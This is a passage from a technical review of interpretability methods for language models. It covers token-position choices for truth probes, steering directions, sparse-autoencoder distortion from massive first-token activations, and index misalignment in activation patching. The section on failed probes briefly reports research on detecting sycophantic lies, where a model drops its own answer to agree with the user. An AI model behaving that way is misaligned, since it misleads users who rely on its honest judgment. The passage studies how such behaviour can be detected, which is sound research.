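This is weaker evidence against the last token than it may seem. A three-way classifier that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained only on the last token did comparably well at that position, so much of the advantage over the older probes appears to come from the third category. The drop when scoring all tokens is also expected, since the older probes were not trained on tokens such as "the". The new probe's better transfer to other subjects does support using more positions. However, the new probe also had extra information during training, because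 the team marked which part of each statement completes the claim. That is easy to mark in "The city of X is in Y" and much harder in ordinary text.

### When the text continues after the answer

The full stop in the Boston example is only one token away from the decisive word, but when a model writes its own answer, the last token can be much further away. Orgad and colleagues looked for signs of wrong answers in hidden states at several positions, including the last prompt token, the last generated token, and the "exact answer" token, which is part of the answer itself. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exact answer token gave the best results in that comparison.

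The hidden state at the last prompt token can show whether the model tends to get a question wrong. But if the model gives ten different answers to the same question, that hidden state is identical for all ten, so a probe on it cannot identify which answers are correct.

Exact answer tokens are hard to locate. If a program searches the output for the known correct answer, finding it already shows that the model was right, so there is nothing left to detect. Using a second language model to find the answer avoids this problem, but it requires more computation for every reading and adds another source of error.

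Wang and colleagues propose a simpler rule: read the last token of the first sentence the model generates. Because of the causal mask, this gives the same vector as cutting off the text after that sentence. They tested the rule by training a small neural network to detect wrong answers from the hidden states, mainly on five question-answering datasets with answers of up to 30 tokens.

When asked which corner of Missouri a radio station is in, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered "The Ozark Mountains" and then repeated that the station was in the Ozark Mountains until it reached the token limit. Mistral 7B Instruct answered the same question in one sentence and stopped. This difference was typical of the two models. The probe on the last generated token had an average AUROC of 0.73 for Llama and 0.85 for Mistral. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score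 than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Truncation raised the average AUROC of every detection method compared, and it helped Llama much more than Mistral. This fits the explanation that text after the answer was the problem, since Mistral's output usually ends after the first sentence anyway. In Llama's hidden states, truncation also raised the ratio of the variance between correct and wrong answers to the variance within each group, from 0.0013 to 0.0185 on TriviaQA and from 0.0016 to 0.0340 on PsiLoQA. The silhouette score, another measure of how well the two groups separate, improved on four datasets but stayed at about zero on HotpotQA.

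Methods that don't use hidden states, such as comparing the wording of several answers, also improved. Part of the benefit may therefore come from removing bad text rather than from the choice of hidden state.

The rule also assumes that the first sentence contains the answer. In another of the team's examples, Llama was asked whether two people had the same nationality. It began with "No", then said that both were American and concluded that the answer was yes, so the correction came after the end of the first sentence. A model that reasons step by step usually gives its answer at the end, so the rule would normally select the wrong position.

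### Results that favour the last token, and one that favours averaging

The strongest evidence for the last token comes from *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026), which probed three instruction-tuned models for the truth of answers to TruthfulQA questions and the sentiment of Yelp reviews. The table gives the AUROC for three ways of scoring a text. For truthfulness, the two pooling methods used only the tokens of the answer.

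| Concept | Model | Last token | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.906 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.957 | 0.950 | 0.865 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma 3 12B | 0.969 | 0.956 | 0.868 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.983 | 0.989 | 0.940 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.968 | 0.983 | 0.890 |
| Sentiment | Gemma 3 12B | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.928 |

The last token was significantly better than the maximum in all six rows, and significantly better than the average for truthfulness in LLaMA and Gemma. The average did slightly better for sentiment, but none of those differences remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

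The comparison with averaging is fair, because Sadeghi and Becker averaged the hidden states and then fitted a new direction to the averages. For the maximum, they fitted the direction at the last token, applied it unchanged to every token and kept the highest score. As they point out, the poor result shows that a last-token direction doesn't carry over to other tokens. A direction fitted to all tokens might have done better. They also tried the maximum with a direction fitted to the averages, and it never did better than the last token, but that direction wasn't fitted to all the individual tokens either.

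Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using the last token, the average over tokens, or every token as a separate example. They chose the average based on how well probes trained on one type of truth, such as definitions, worked on others, such as facts about fictional worlds.

Two decisions may have tilted this comparison towards averaging. Ying and colleagues first used averaged hidden states to shortlist five layers and compared the alternatives only in those. They also tested every probe on averaged hidden states, including the probes they had trained on the last token. The Yelp and TruthfulQA experiments had the same kind of mismatch with the maximum, but here it puts the last token at a disadvantage. The two results don't really contradict each other, because the two teams used different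 texts, and one measured accuracy within a dataset while the other measured transfer between datasets.

Which token comes last may also matter, since a full stop and a colon could have quite different hidden states. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) checked this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. In one prompt, they asked whether a statement was correct and ended with "Answer:". Replacing the colon with a full stop hardly changed the truth direction, especially in the later layers, where the truth of a statement becomes readable.

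The result shows that the choice of punctuation mark matters little, but it is weaker evidence about position, because both versions put the last token in the same place. When Poulis and colleagues left out the word "Answer", so that the prompt ended with the statement, the truth direction was very similar to the one for the statement alone. With "Answer:" at the end, the two directions were very different, and for simple facts almost at right angles. Even a prompt that began with four unrelated words and ended with "Answer:" gave a direction quite unlike the one for the statement alone, though the difference was smaller than with a real question.

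Where the prompt ends relative to the statement therefore seems to matter. The experiment can't fully separate this effect from the meaning of the cue, since "Answer:" also indicates that a response comes next. A probe that works on the last token of a plain statement may not work on the last token of a chat prompt.

### What each choice costs

Reading the last token takes the least work, since it uses one vector per text and leaves no position to tune, but it depends on the information still being readable at the end.

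Averaging avoids that risk but dilutes information that is concentrated in a few places. Suppose that only one of n positions carries a signal of size s, and that every position has independent noise with standard deviation σ. At the right position, the ratio of signal to noise is s/σ. In the average it is

(s/n) / (σ/√n) = s / (σ√n)

Averaging over 25 tokens cuts the signal-to-noise ratio to a fifth of its single-token value if only one position carries the signal, and makes it five times as high if all 25 do. Both effects are smaller in practice because the noise in real hidden states isn't independent across positions. They may still explain why averaging helped slightly with sentiment, which is spread over a whole review, and not with truthfulness.

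In a decoder, an average also includes early positions, whose hidden states can't reflect decisive words that come later. Springer and colleagues addressed this problem by feeding in the text twice. Including the first token can also make the average depend on the text's length. If one dimension of that token's hidden state is always 1,000 and the other tokens have values near zero there, the average in that dimension is about 100 for a text of 10 tokens and about 20 for one of 50. A probe could then infer the text's length from this dimension, and would appear to detect truth or sentiment if length correlates with the label. Sadeghi and Becker avoided part of this problem by leaving out special tokens.

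Maximum pooling preserves a signal at a single position without diluting it, but it also picks up the largest noise value. For independent, normally distributed noise, the highest of 10 values is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100 is about 2.5. Longer texts therefore tend to get higher scores regardless of their content.

"Max pooling" refers to several different operations. Ma and colleagues took the largest value in each dimension across tokens, which can combine values from many tokens into a vector that matches none of them. Sadeghi and Becker took the highest probe score, which always comes from one token. *MaxPoolBERT* takes the maximum across layers and uses an attention step to combine the tokens.

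Learned pooling can find the useful positions if there are enough labelled texts, but the pooling network may also compute part of the answer that the analyst is looking for in the model. Suppose a flexible pooling network has been trained on many statements about cities and reads the vectors for "Boston" and "US". It could have learned which cities are in the US and use that to classify the statement as true or false. High accuracy would then show that the model had represented the two names, but not that it had computed whether the statement was true. A simple weighted average of the positions followed by a linear probe is less able to compute the answer itself.

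Searching over positions keeps the probe simple, but the best of many results will look good partly by chance. Suppose a probe has a true accuracy of 50 percent at each of 20 positions, and the analyst tests each on 100 texts. The measured accuracies will have a standard deviation of 5 points. If they are independent, the best one will average about 59 percent, even though no position carries any information. Searching 32 layers as well makes the problem worse, because the analyst is then choosing from 640 probes.

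The solution is to choose the position on one set of texts and report the accuracy on another. Sadeghi and Becker did this when choosing the best direction for each type of reading. Ying and colleagues tuned their probe for transfer between types of truth and then reported transfer between the same types, so those scores may be slightly too high. A search also requires each position to mean the same thing in every text, which is true of "the last token of the country's name" but usually not of "token 7".

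### Directions for steering

Some researchers steer a model by adding a probe's direction to its hidden states to change its output. A direction that works well as a probe may steer poorly, even at the same position. In Sadeghi and Becker's models, the best probe direction for truthfulness had only 21 to 64 percent of the steering effect of a simpler direction, the difference between the average hidden states of true and false answers. They compared the two at strengths that disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally. A position chosen for its probe accuracy therefore may not provide a good steering direction.

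The texts used to extract the direction also matter. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker extracted directions from the last token of the first 120 words of a review, then applied them at the end of a different kind of text, 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was". The best direction was 27 to 56 percent more effective than the simple difference of averages. When the texts for the two steps matched, this advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

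Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad provide some indirect evidence on position. They added truth directions to the hidden state just before the word that completes a claim, for example after "The city of Riga is in". They then measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than the probability of a random one. The standardised effect was 0.439 for the direction from the multiple-instance probe, compared with 0.411 and 0.155 for two older methods that use only the last token.

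The first two numbers are close, so a direction computed at the full stop can steer well when applied at an earlier position. The large gap between the two last-token methods suggests that how the direction is computed matters at least as much as which token position it comes from. Measuring the effect of position alone would require computing the direction in the same way at several positions and applying each one at the same place.

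### What a failed probe does not show

A model may represent the truth of a claim even if a probe can't read it at the full stop. The probe's failure applies only to one type of classifier, trained on one set of texts, at one position in one layer. The information may be at the word that completed the claim, or it may appear at the full stop only in a later layer. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe for simple equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an AUROC of about 0.65 in layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, well below its score in later layers at the same position.

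The probe may also have learned the wrong direction. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on other types of truth were close to useless (AUROC around 0.55) for detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all types together, including these lies, did well on all of them with the same layer and the same averaging, so the activations already contained the information and only the earlier probes' direction was wrong.

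A linear probe can also miss information that a nonlinear one would find, and with few training texts, even a suitable probe may fail. A failed probe shows for certain that the information is absent only if the position could not have received it, as with "Boston" in the example, which cannot receive information from later words in the sentence.

A probe's failure at one position is more informative when the same kind of probe succeeds at another. If probes trained separately at each position succeed at "US" but fail at the full stop in the same layer, the information probably didn't reach the full stop in a form that a linear classifier can read. That shows something about how the model moves information between positions, but it isn't evidence that the model doesn't know where Boston is.

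## How do extreme first-token activations distort learned features?

A probe reads the hidden state at a position the analyst picks, while sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a common tool for finding features without labels, usually train on hidden states from all positions together. Position still affects SAEs because the massive activations at the first token are so large that one or two percent of the tokens can account for nearly all the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that this can make an SAE look almost perfect when it isn't. It can also fill the list of the most important features with ones that a second training run wouldn't find.

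### One token in a hundred

An SAE rewrites a hidden state x as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. In the TopK version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to OpenAI's language models, the calculation is

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder W_enc gives every feature a score, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder W_dec multiplies each feature's direction by its score and adds up the results. Training minimises the squared distance between x and the reconstruction x̂. Ideally, each feature stands for something the model uses. For example, one feature in GPT-2 is active on text inside quotation marks.

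Variance depends on squared distances, so a few very long vectors can account for most of it. Suppose one token in 100 lies 3,000 units from all the others along a single direction, and the variance in all other directions adds up to 3,000. The variance along that single direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 3,000² = 89,100, which is 97 percent of the total. These numbers are made up, but Delisle and Tan measured a similar percentage in the middle of GPT-2. The direction with the most variance is called the first principal component, or PC1.

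### How 99.96 percent can hide an error of 33 percent

The usual score for an SAE is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average hidden state and both sums run over all tokens. The score splits into two parts:

1. Write the error x − x̂ as a part along PC1 plus a part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, its squared length is the sum of the two squared lengths.
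2. The same holds for x − x̄, so the total variance is also a sum of two parts. Let w be PC1's share of it.
3. Divide each part of the error by the variance in the same directions. This gives one FVU for PC1 and one for everything else.
4. Weighting each by its share of the variance gives back the total:

FVU(total) = w · FVU(PC1) + (1 − w) · FVU(rest)

In Qwen2.5 7B, w is 0.99888. The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost exactly, so the first term is close to zero. They left 33.0 percent of the remaining variance unexplained, but this error has a weight of only 0.00112, so the second term is about 0.0004 (0.00112 × 0.330). The SAEs therefore explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside PC1.

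The gap was smaller in the eight other models for which Delisle and Tan report both figures. The SAEs for these models left 0.4 to 6.7 percent of the total variance unexplained, and 11 to 28 percent of the variance outside PC1.

PC1's share of the total variance also depends on text length, because each text has only one first token. A published SAE for Pythia-160M left 2.4 percent of the total variance unexplained on 128-token chunks and 11.9 percent on 2,049-token chunks. This makes the SAE look five times worse on the longer chunks, although its error outside PC1 fell slightly, from 19.4 to 17.8 percent. Total scores from different text lengths therefore can't be compared.

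### Important features that don't recur

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on the middle layer of each of ten models, using 5 million tokens from Wikipedia articles and 64 active features per token. For most models they trained five SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. They counted a feature as recurring if it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some feature in another run. They ranked each feature by how much the model's prediction loss rose when they zeroed it in the reconstruction.

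In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. One would expect the opposite, since the model and the data should determine important features more strongly. The table gives recurrence rates for six of the models. The last two columns show the results when Delisle and Tan removed PC1 before training.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | All features | Top 50 | Top 50, PC1 removed | Reduction in error outside PC1 |
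|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% | 33.9% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% | 1.6% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 47.0% | 47.5% | 81.0% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 0.8% |

In seven of the ten models, the top 50 features recurred less often than features in general. In the two Gemma models, where the first principal component (PC1) explains the smallest share of the variance, the top 50 recurred more often. The same contrast appears between layers of Pythia-1.4B. At its last layer, PC1 explains only 11 percent of the variance, and 96 percent of the top 50 recurred without any correction.

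### How features share out PC1

A single feature pointing along PC1 could reconstruct it, but so could several features together. Let v be the PC1 direction and u any direction perpendicular to it. Two features with the directions 0.5v + 0.87u and 0.5v − 0.87u, each with a score of 1,000, add up to 1,000v because their u parts cancel.

Another run might use a different direction u′ in place of u. If u′ is perpendicular to both u and v, the cosine between features from the two runs is only 0.25, so they don't count as recurring, even though both runs reconstruct the token perfectly. Such features also look important because setting one of them to zero removes half of v and adds an error of length 870 along u, where the original hidden state had no component.

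Delisle and Tan call these features tiles. Each model had between 38 and 106 of them, about 1 percent of the features in use, and at most 2.6 percent of them recurred. To check that broken cancellation causes the damage, they removed only the part of each top-50 feature that lies outside PC1. The loss rose by between 71 percent (Llama 3.1 8B) and 107 percent (Gemma 2 9B) of the increase caused by removing the whole feature, so in most models little of the damage comes from losing PC1 itself.

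TopK allows this because it limits how many features are active but not how large their scores are. The pair in the example needs scores totalling 2,000, whereas a single aligned feature needs only 1,000, so a penalty on the size of the scores should favour aligned features. In GPT-2, such a penalty raised recurrence among the top 50 from 6.4 to 94.9 percent and hardly changed the reconstruction error. But the number of partly aligned features rose from 65 to about 1,300, most of which now recurred, whereas the example would suggest a single aligned feature for PC1. The penalty therefore makes the solution more reproducible, but the two-feature example is too simple to describe what the SAE learns under it.

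The low recurrence rates also depend on how importance is measured. When the team replaced a feature's score with another of its own nonzero scores, instead of zero, 83 percent of GPT-2's top 50 recurred without any correction. In Pythia-1.4B, only 27.5 percent did. A tile that is active mainly on the first token has nearly the same score every time, so swapping scores changes little, while zeroing the score does a lot of damage. This resembles the earlier distinction between a token that the model needs and one that informs its answer.

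The most direct evidence that position determines the ranking comes from GPT-2. With the same trained SAEs, excluding the first position when measuring the loss raised recurrence among the top 50 features from 5.5 to 70 percent. Most of the features that had seemed most important in GPT-2 therefore ranked so high because of position 0.

### Removing PC1 before training

Delisle and Tan propose correcting the distortion by subtracting each hidden state's PC1 component, training the SAE on what is left, and adding the component back before passing the reconstruction to the model. The model keeps the signal it needs for attention sinks, and the SAE no longer has to reproduce it.

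Removing PC1 raised recurrence among the top 50 to between 73 and 99.5 percent in all the affected models, but reconstruction outside PC1 improved a lot only in Qwen. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the standard SAE's 64 active features were partly aligned with PC1 in Qwen, GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B. On ordinary tokens, about 27 of the 64 were partly aligned with PC1 in Qwen, compared with fewer than 3 in the other two models, so removing PC1 freed far more features in Qwen. Storing the PC1 component adds a 65th number per token. When the SAE used 63 features plus PC1 to keep the total at 64, Qwen kept 99 percent of its improvement and three other models kept 68 to 80 percent.

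Inserting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction into a model makes the model's predictions worse. Removing the first principal component reduced this loss by 44 percent in Qwen and by 11 percent or less in the other models.

Several problems remained after the correction. The SAEs still left 11 to 28 percent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, and the recurrence rate across all features stayed between 44 and 68 percent. The performance of classifiers that used 20 SAE features to detect things like sentiment or news topic changed by less than one percentage point on average. The top features became easier for language models to describe in GPT-2, Qwen and the larger Pythia models, but harder in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

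The corrected rankings helped the team find features that control behaviour in some models. The team edited five of the top 50 features to try to make a model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. Removing PC1 raised the success rate from zero to 7.1 percent in GPT-2, 37.5 percent in Pythia-1.4B and 2.0 percent in Qwen. In Gemma 2 2B, the edits worked about 64 percent of the time with either ranking.

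An analyst with an existing SAE can get much of the benefit without retraining by leaving PC1-aligned features out of the ranking. This removed at most 4 percent of the features in use, and 77.5 to 96 percent of the new top 50 recurred. The reconstruction doesn't improve, because the SAE is unchanged.

### Why it isn't enough to discard position 0

If the first token causes the problem, the obvious solution is to leave position 0 out of the training data. Delisle and Tan tested how this changes PC1's share of the variance, recomputing PC1 each time, on texts of at most 128 tokens.

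| Model | All tokens | Without position 0 | Without position 0 and special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with BOS | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no added BOS | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, with BOS | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

The rule works for GPT-2 and for Llama with BOS, but it fails for Llama without BOS, even though the weights are the same. Excluding position 0 in that case lowers the ratio of PC1's variance to all other variance from about 56 to about 10, so PC1 still dominates. This fits the earlier observation by Owen and colleagues that a small Llama model without BOS also uses a full stop as a sink.

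Delisle and Tan found further evidence for this when they replaced each token's PC1 value with the average for its position. The prediction loss hardly changed in GPT-2 (3.93 both times) or in Llama with BOS (2.60 both times), so PC1 can be predicted almost entirely from position in these models. In Qwen the loss rose from 2.58 to 4.44, probably because its extreme values occur at positions that vary from text to text, so a fixed index can't locate them.

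In Gemma, the BOS token seems to cause most of the problem, but discarding index 0 doesn't reliably remove that token. With texts of up to 512 tokens, leaving out index 0 didn't change PC1's share at all. This could happen if the software padded the start of shorter texts, moving BOS away from index 0.

Always discarding position 0 assumes a fixed index, just as always reading the last token does. This assumption needs to be checked for each model and each way of preparing the text. The check takes little compute, since it only requires recomputing PC1's share of the variance after the exclusion to see whether it has fallen.

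Image models can have the same problem without any special token in the data. DINOv2, a vision transformer from Meta, turns an image into a grid of patch tokens. Delisle and Tan left out its special [CLS] token and trained SAEs on the patches alone, using 512 small photographs. PC1 still accounted for 96.2 percent of the variance. The SAEs left 1.3 percent of the total variance unexplained, but 34.3 percent of the variance outside PC1, a share about 26 times as large.

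Removing PC1 helped little here. The error outside PC1 fell only to 33.3 percent, and the share of all features that recurred dropped from 29 to 17 percent. In a version of DINOv2 trained with register tokens, which give the model a separate place for internal computation, PC1's share was 4 percent and the two scores were nearly equal. But the error outside PC1 was 44 percent, so the registers made the total score less misleading without making the patches easier to reconstruct.

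### Filtering, normalising and cosine scoring

Norm filtering drops tokens whose hidden states are unusually long, whatever their position. The developers of Qwen Scope, a set of published SAEs for Qwen models, used such a filter in training but didn't specify the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length on Qwen3 8B. In the early and middle layers they tested, all three removed the same 0.8 percent of tokens. Before filtering, the error outside PC1 was roughly 90 to 220 times the total error, and afterward the two were about equal. In a later layer, the highest cutoff removed no tokens, so the choice of cutoff can matter.

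An SAE trained this way is not trained on the extreme tokens and reconstructs them very badly. When the team trained one on GPT-2 and inserted its reconstructions at every token, the prediction loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for a standard SAE. It is therefore better to leave the original hidden states in place at the filtered tokens. On the remaining tokens, filtering made almost no difference in GPT-2, but in Qwen2.5 7B it raised the error outside PC1 from 27.8 to 34.3 percent. Filtering also discards any information that a full stop with massive activations might hold.

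Per-token normalisation keeps every token but rescales its hidden state to length 1. A first token of length 3,000 then counts the same as an ordinary one of length 50, instead of having 3,600 times its weight in a sum of squares. Gao and colleagues used this normalisation in 2024 and suspected that one of its main effects was to reduce the weight of the first positions. Delisle and Tan's measurements on OpenAI's published GPT-2 SAEs support this. The error outside PC1 was 10.9 times the total error in the original space, but only 1.03 times in the normalised space.

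Normalisation worked less well for Qwen2.5 7B. After Delisle and Tan scaled the reconstructions back to their original lengths, the error outside PC1 was 47 percent, compared with 32 percent for a standard SAE in the same test. Scaling back multiplies any error on an extreme activation by that activation's length, which may explain much of the difference.

Cosine scoring changes how the encoder picks features. A standard score grows with the length of the hidden state as well as with its alignment with the feature, although the model itself rescales hidden states before each attention or feed-forward step. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, replace the standard score with

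sᵢ = eᵇ ‖x‖ᵃ cos(x, wᵢ) + bᵢ

where x is the centred hidden state, wᵢ is the encoder's direction for feature i, and training sets a, b and bᵢ. With a = 1 this is essentially the standard score, and with a = 0 length has no effect. Suppose one token has length 100 and a cosine of 0.2 with a feature, and another has length 40 and a cosine of 0.4. Leaving out the constants, the standard scores are 20 and 16, so the longer but less aligned token wins. With a = 0.26, the value that training arrived at, the scores are 0.66 and 1.04, and the better-aligned token wins.

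Activation length matters most when tokens compete for features. Naihin and Stambler mainly used a variant of TopK that keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens. On Qwen3 8B, the standard and cosine versions both explained 77 percent of the variance, but the single best feature for a classification task was right 81.3 percent of the time with cosine scoring that used a separate exponent for each feature, compared with 66.7 percent with standard scoring. The gain was only 5 to 7 points when features were selected separately for each token. Within one token, length multiplies all the standard scores equally, so it can change their order only through the constants bᵢ.

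Removing length entirely doesn't work. With pure cosine scores and no scaling, 97 percent of the features were never active, because the decoder could not match the size of the real hidden states. Cosine scoring also did worse on sentiment and lost its advantage in the deep layers of three models with an older type of normalisation.

These results are only indirect evidence about the first token, because Naihin and Stambler compared the quarter of hidden states with the largest norms to the rest and didn't single out position 0. Cosine scoring leaves the squared error unchanged, so a few extreme tokens can still dominate both the training loss and the variance explained.

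## When does the same index mean different things in different inputs?

Indices count tokens, not words, regardless of grammatical role, so the same index can select a verb in one prompt and part of a name in another. An average or comparison at a fixed index then involves hidden states that have little in common. Delisle and Tan may have had this problem when they left out index 0 to remove Gemma's BOS token.

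### A name with one token more

Suppose a tokenizer keeps "John" whole but splits "Monk" into "Mon" and "k". *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) shows this split of "Monk" in a text about Thelonious Monk. The table compares the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the same prompt with "Monk" in place of "John". Both start with BOS at index 0.

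| Index | Prompt with "John" | Prompt with "Monk" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | and | and |
| 4 | John | Mon |
| 5 | went | k |
| 6 | to | went |
| 10 | John | , |
| 11 | gave | Mon |
| 14 | to | a |
| 16 | (no token) | to |

Index 5 is a verb in one prompt and half of a name in the other. After the second mention of the name, matching tokens are two positions apart. Counting from the end aligns only the last few tokens. Index −4 is "gave" in both prompts, but index −6 is a comma in one and "Mon" in the other.

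Even the same word can vary in length. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four.

### Padding, BOS and chat templates

To process several texts at once, software usually adds padding tokens to the shorter ones until all have the same length. The table shows which tokens the first and last indices select in the "John" prompt under different settings.

| Setting | Index 0 | Index −1 |
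|---|---|---|
| Decoder, no BOS | When | to |
| Decoder, BOS added | BOS | to |
| BOS added, padding on the right | BOS | padding |
| BOS added, padding on the left | padding | to |
| Chat template that opens the model's turn | BOS or the template's first marker | end of the marker that opens the model's turn |
| Chat template that stops after the user's turn | BOS or the template's first marker | end-of-turn marker or a line break after it |
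| BERT, no padding | [CLS] | [SEP] |

With right padding, a probe at index −1 may read a padding token instead of the last real token, and this error can be hard to notice. In a causal decoder, a padding token after the text can usually attend to the text, so its hidden state contains some information about the text and the probe may still work fairly well. The amount of padding also depends on the other texts in the batch, so the same sentence can give a different vector at −1 in two runs. It's safer to calculate the index of the last real token for each text. With right padding, that index is the number of real tokens minus one.

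Adding a BOS token moves all the other tokens one position to the right. Index −1 still selects the same token, but its hidden state can change a lot in models that always had BOS in training. If both the chat template and the tokenizer add BOS, indices 0 and 1 are both BOS tokens. Chat templates can also insert a system message before the user's text, which may move the text by dozens of positions.

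A token's index can also change with the number of rows in the input. TabPFN is a transformer that makes predictions from tables. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), the token for the label to predict is at index 264 with one test row and at index 327 with 64. With one row, replacing the activation at index 264 fully restored the original output, and no other position restored much. With 64 rows, no position restored much, not even the label token at index 327, because the experiment averaged the output over all rows. A weak effect at index 264 with 64 rows could therefore come from targeting the wrong token, but correcting the index wouldn't have made the effect strong.

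### What a misaligned patch does

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with an activation from another, so the analyst has to decide which positions correspond. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses the prompt "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "linguist". This is the source prompt. The destination prompt has "actor" instead of "linguist". The experiment has three steps:

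1. Run the model on the source prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the destination prompt and record the output.
3. Run the destination prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and position with the stored one.

A common way to express the result is the fraction of the difference that the patch restores:

R = (patched score − destination score) / (source score − destination score)

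If the score for "linguist" over "actor" is 4 on the source prompt, −4 on the destination prompt and 2 after the patch, the patch has closed 6 of the 8 points between the prompts, so R is 0.75. In the three language models tested, the most effective position to patch moved from the subject in early layers to the final token in late layers.

Suppose the tokenizer splits "linguist" into "ling" and "uist" but keeps "actor" whole, and neither prompt has BOS. At index 1, the patch replaces "actor" with "ling". The hidden state of "ling" can't depend on "uist", which comes later, so the model may not answer "linguist". The analyst would then conclude that the subject matters little, although a correct patch would have had a large effect.

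At index 5, the patch replaces "student" with "the". Both prompts contain "student" in the same role, so an aligned patch of its embedding would change nothing. The misaligned patch removes the word, so any resulting change in the output is an artifact of the misalignment.

Many analysts avoid the problem by using only prompt pairs with the same number of tokens. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) and *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) both do this. Less common words tend to have more tokens and are harder to match, so the results may apply mainly to common words.

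Even prompts of equal length can have the same word at different indices. "When John and Monk went" and "When Monk and John went" have the same number of tokens, but "and" is at different indices because the two names differ in token length. *What's in a Name?* (2026), which tests how models use the form of drug names, therefore requires both the names and the full prompts to match in length. After this filter and another for a clear difference in output, 168 sets of prompts remained.

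Sometimes the shift is known exactly. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) puts m trained vectors in front of a prompt, so token i of the original prompt becomes token i + m of the new one.

### Positions that lose their own token

Even when positions are aligned correctly, the hidden state at a token may no longer identify that token. In 2024, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to predict the token at a position, the three tokens before it and the next one. They tested the Llama 2 probes on 5,063 factual prompts that the model had completed correctly.

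Accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of a subject, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", but not at earlier subject tokens such as "Star". The last tokens of multi-token words showed the same effect, which Feucht and colleagues call erasure. They suggest that the model overwrites information about the separate tokens as it combines them into one unit of meaning.

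The probes show that token identity becomes harder to read linearly, but the information could survive in another form. Feucht and colleagues used this erasure to find token sequences in Wikipedia text that a model may treat as single units. In Llama 2, 44.9 percent of the sequences they found were multi-token words or names, compared with 5 percent in Llama 3. Llama 3 has a vocabulary four times as large, and many of its sequences were longer expressions or pieces of code. It is plausible that erasure marks these units, but the evidence comes from two models in one family.

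Patching results fit the idea that information about a name collects at its last token. In Meditron3, a medical language model, *What's in a Name?* reports these peak effects:

| Position | Layer of the peak | Peak effect |
|---|---|---|
| First token of the drug name | 1 | 0.004 |
| Second-to-last token of the name | 3 | 0.086 |
| Last token of the name | 4 | 0.176 |
| Last token of the prompt | 25 | 0.273 |

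An analyst who aligned drug names by their first token would find almost no effect. Aligning the last tokens is usually better for names of different lengths.

### Adding up all positions

Giving each component a single score for the whole prompt avoids the need to align positions. But if that score is an average over positions, an attention head with an effect of +0.4 at one position and −0.4 at another scores zero, so it looks irrelevant although it affects the output at both.

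The zero is the right answer to some questions. If the effects are additive, replacing the head's output at both positions at once would leave the model's output unchanged. But someone who uses the zero to work out how the model computes its answer would miss a head that takes part in the computation twice.

Summing effects across positions can also make a component look too important. A component with an effect of 0.1 at each of 15 positions has a total of 1.5 and would rank above one with an effect of 1.0 at a single decisive position.

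In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured both problems in the smallest GPT-2. They looked for a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to perform a task. A circuit consists of components, such as attention heads and feed-forward layers, and the connections between them, called edges. The task was indirect object identification (IOI), which uses prompts like the one about Mary and John.

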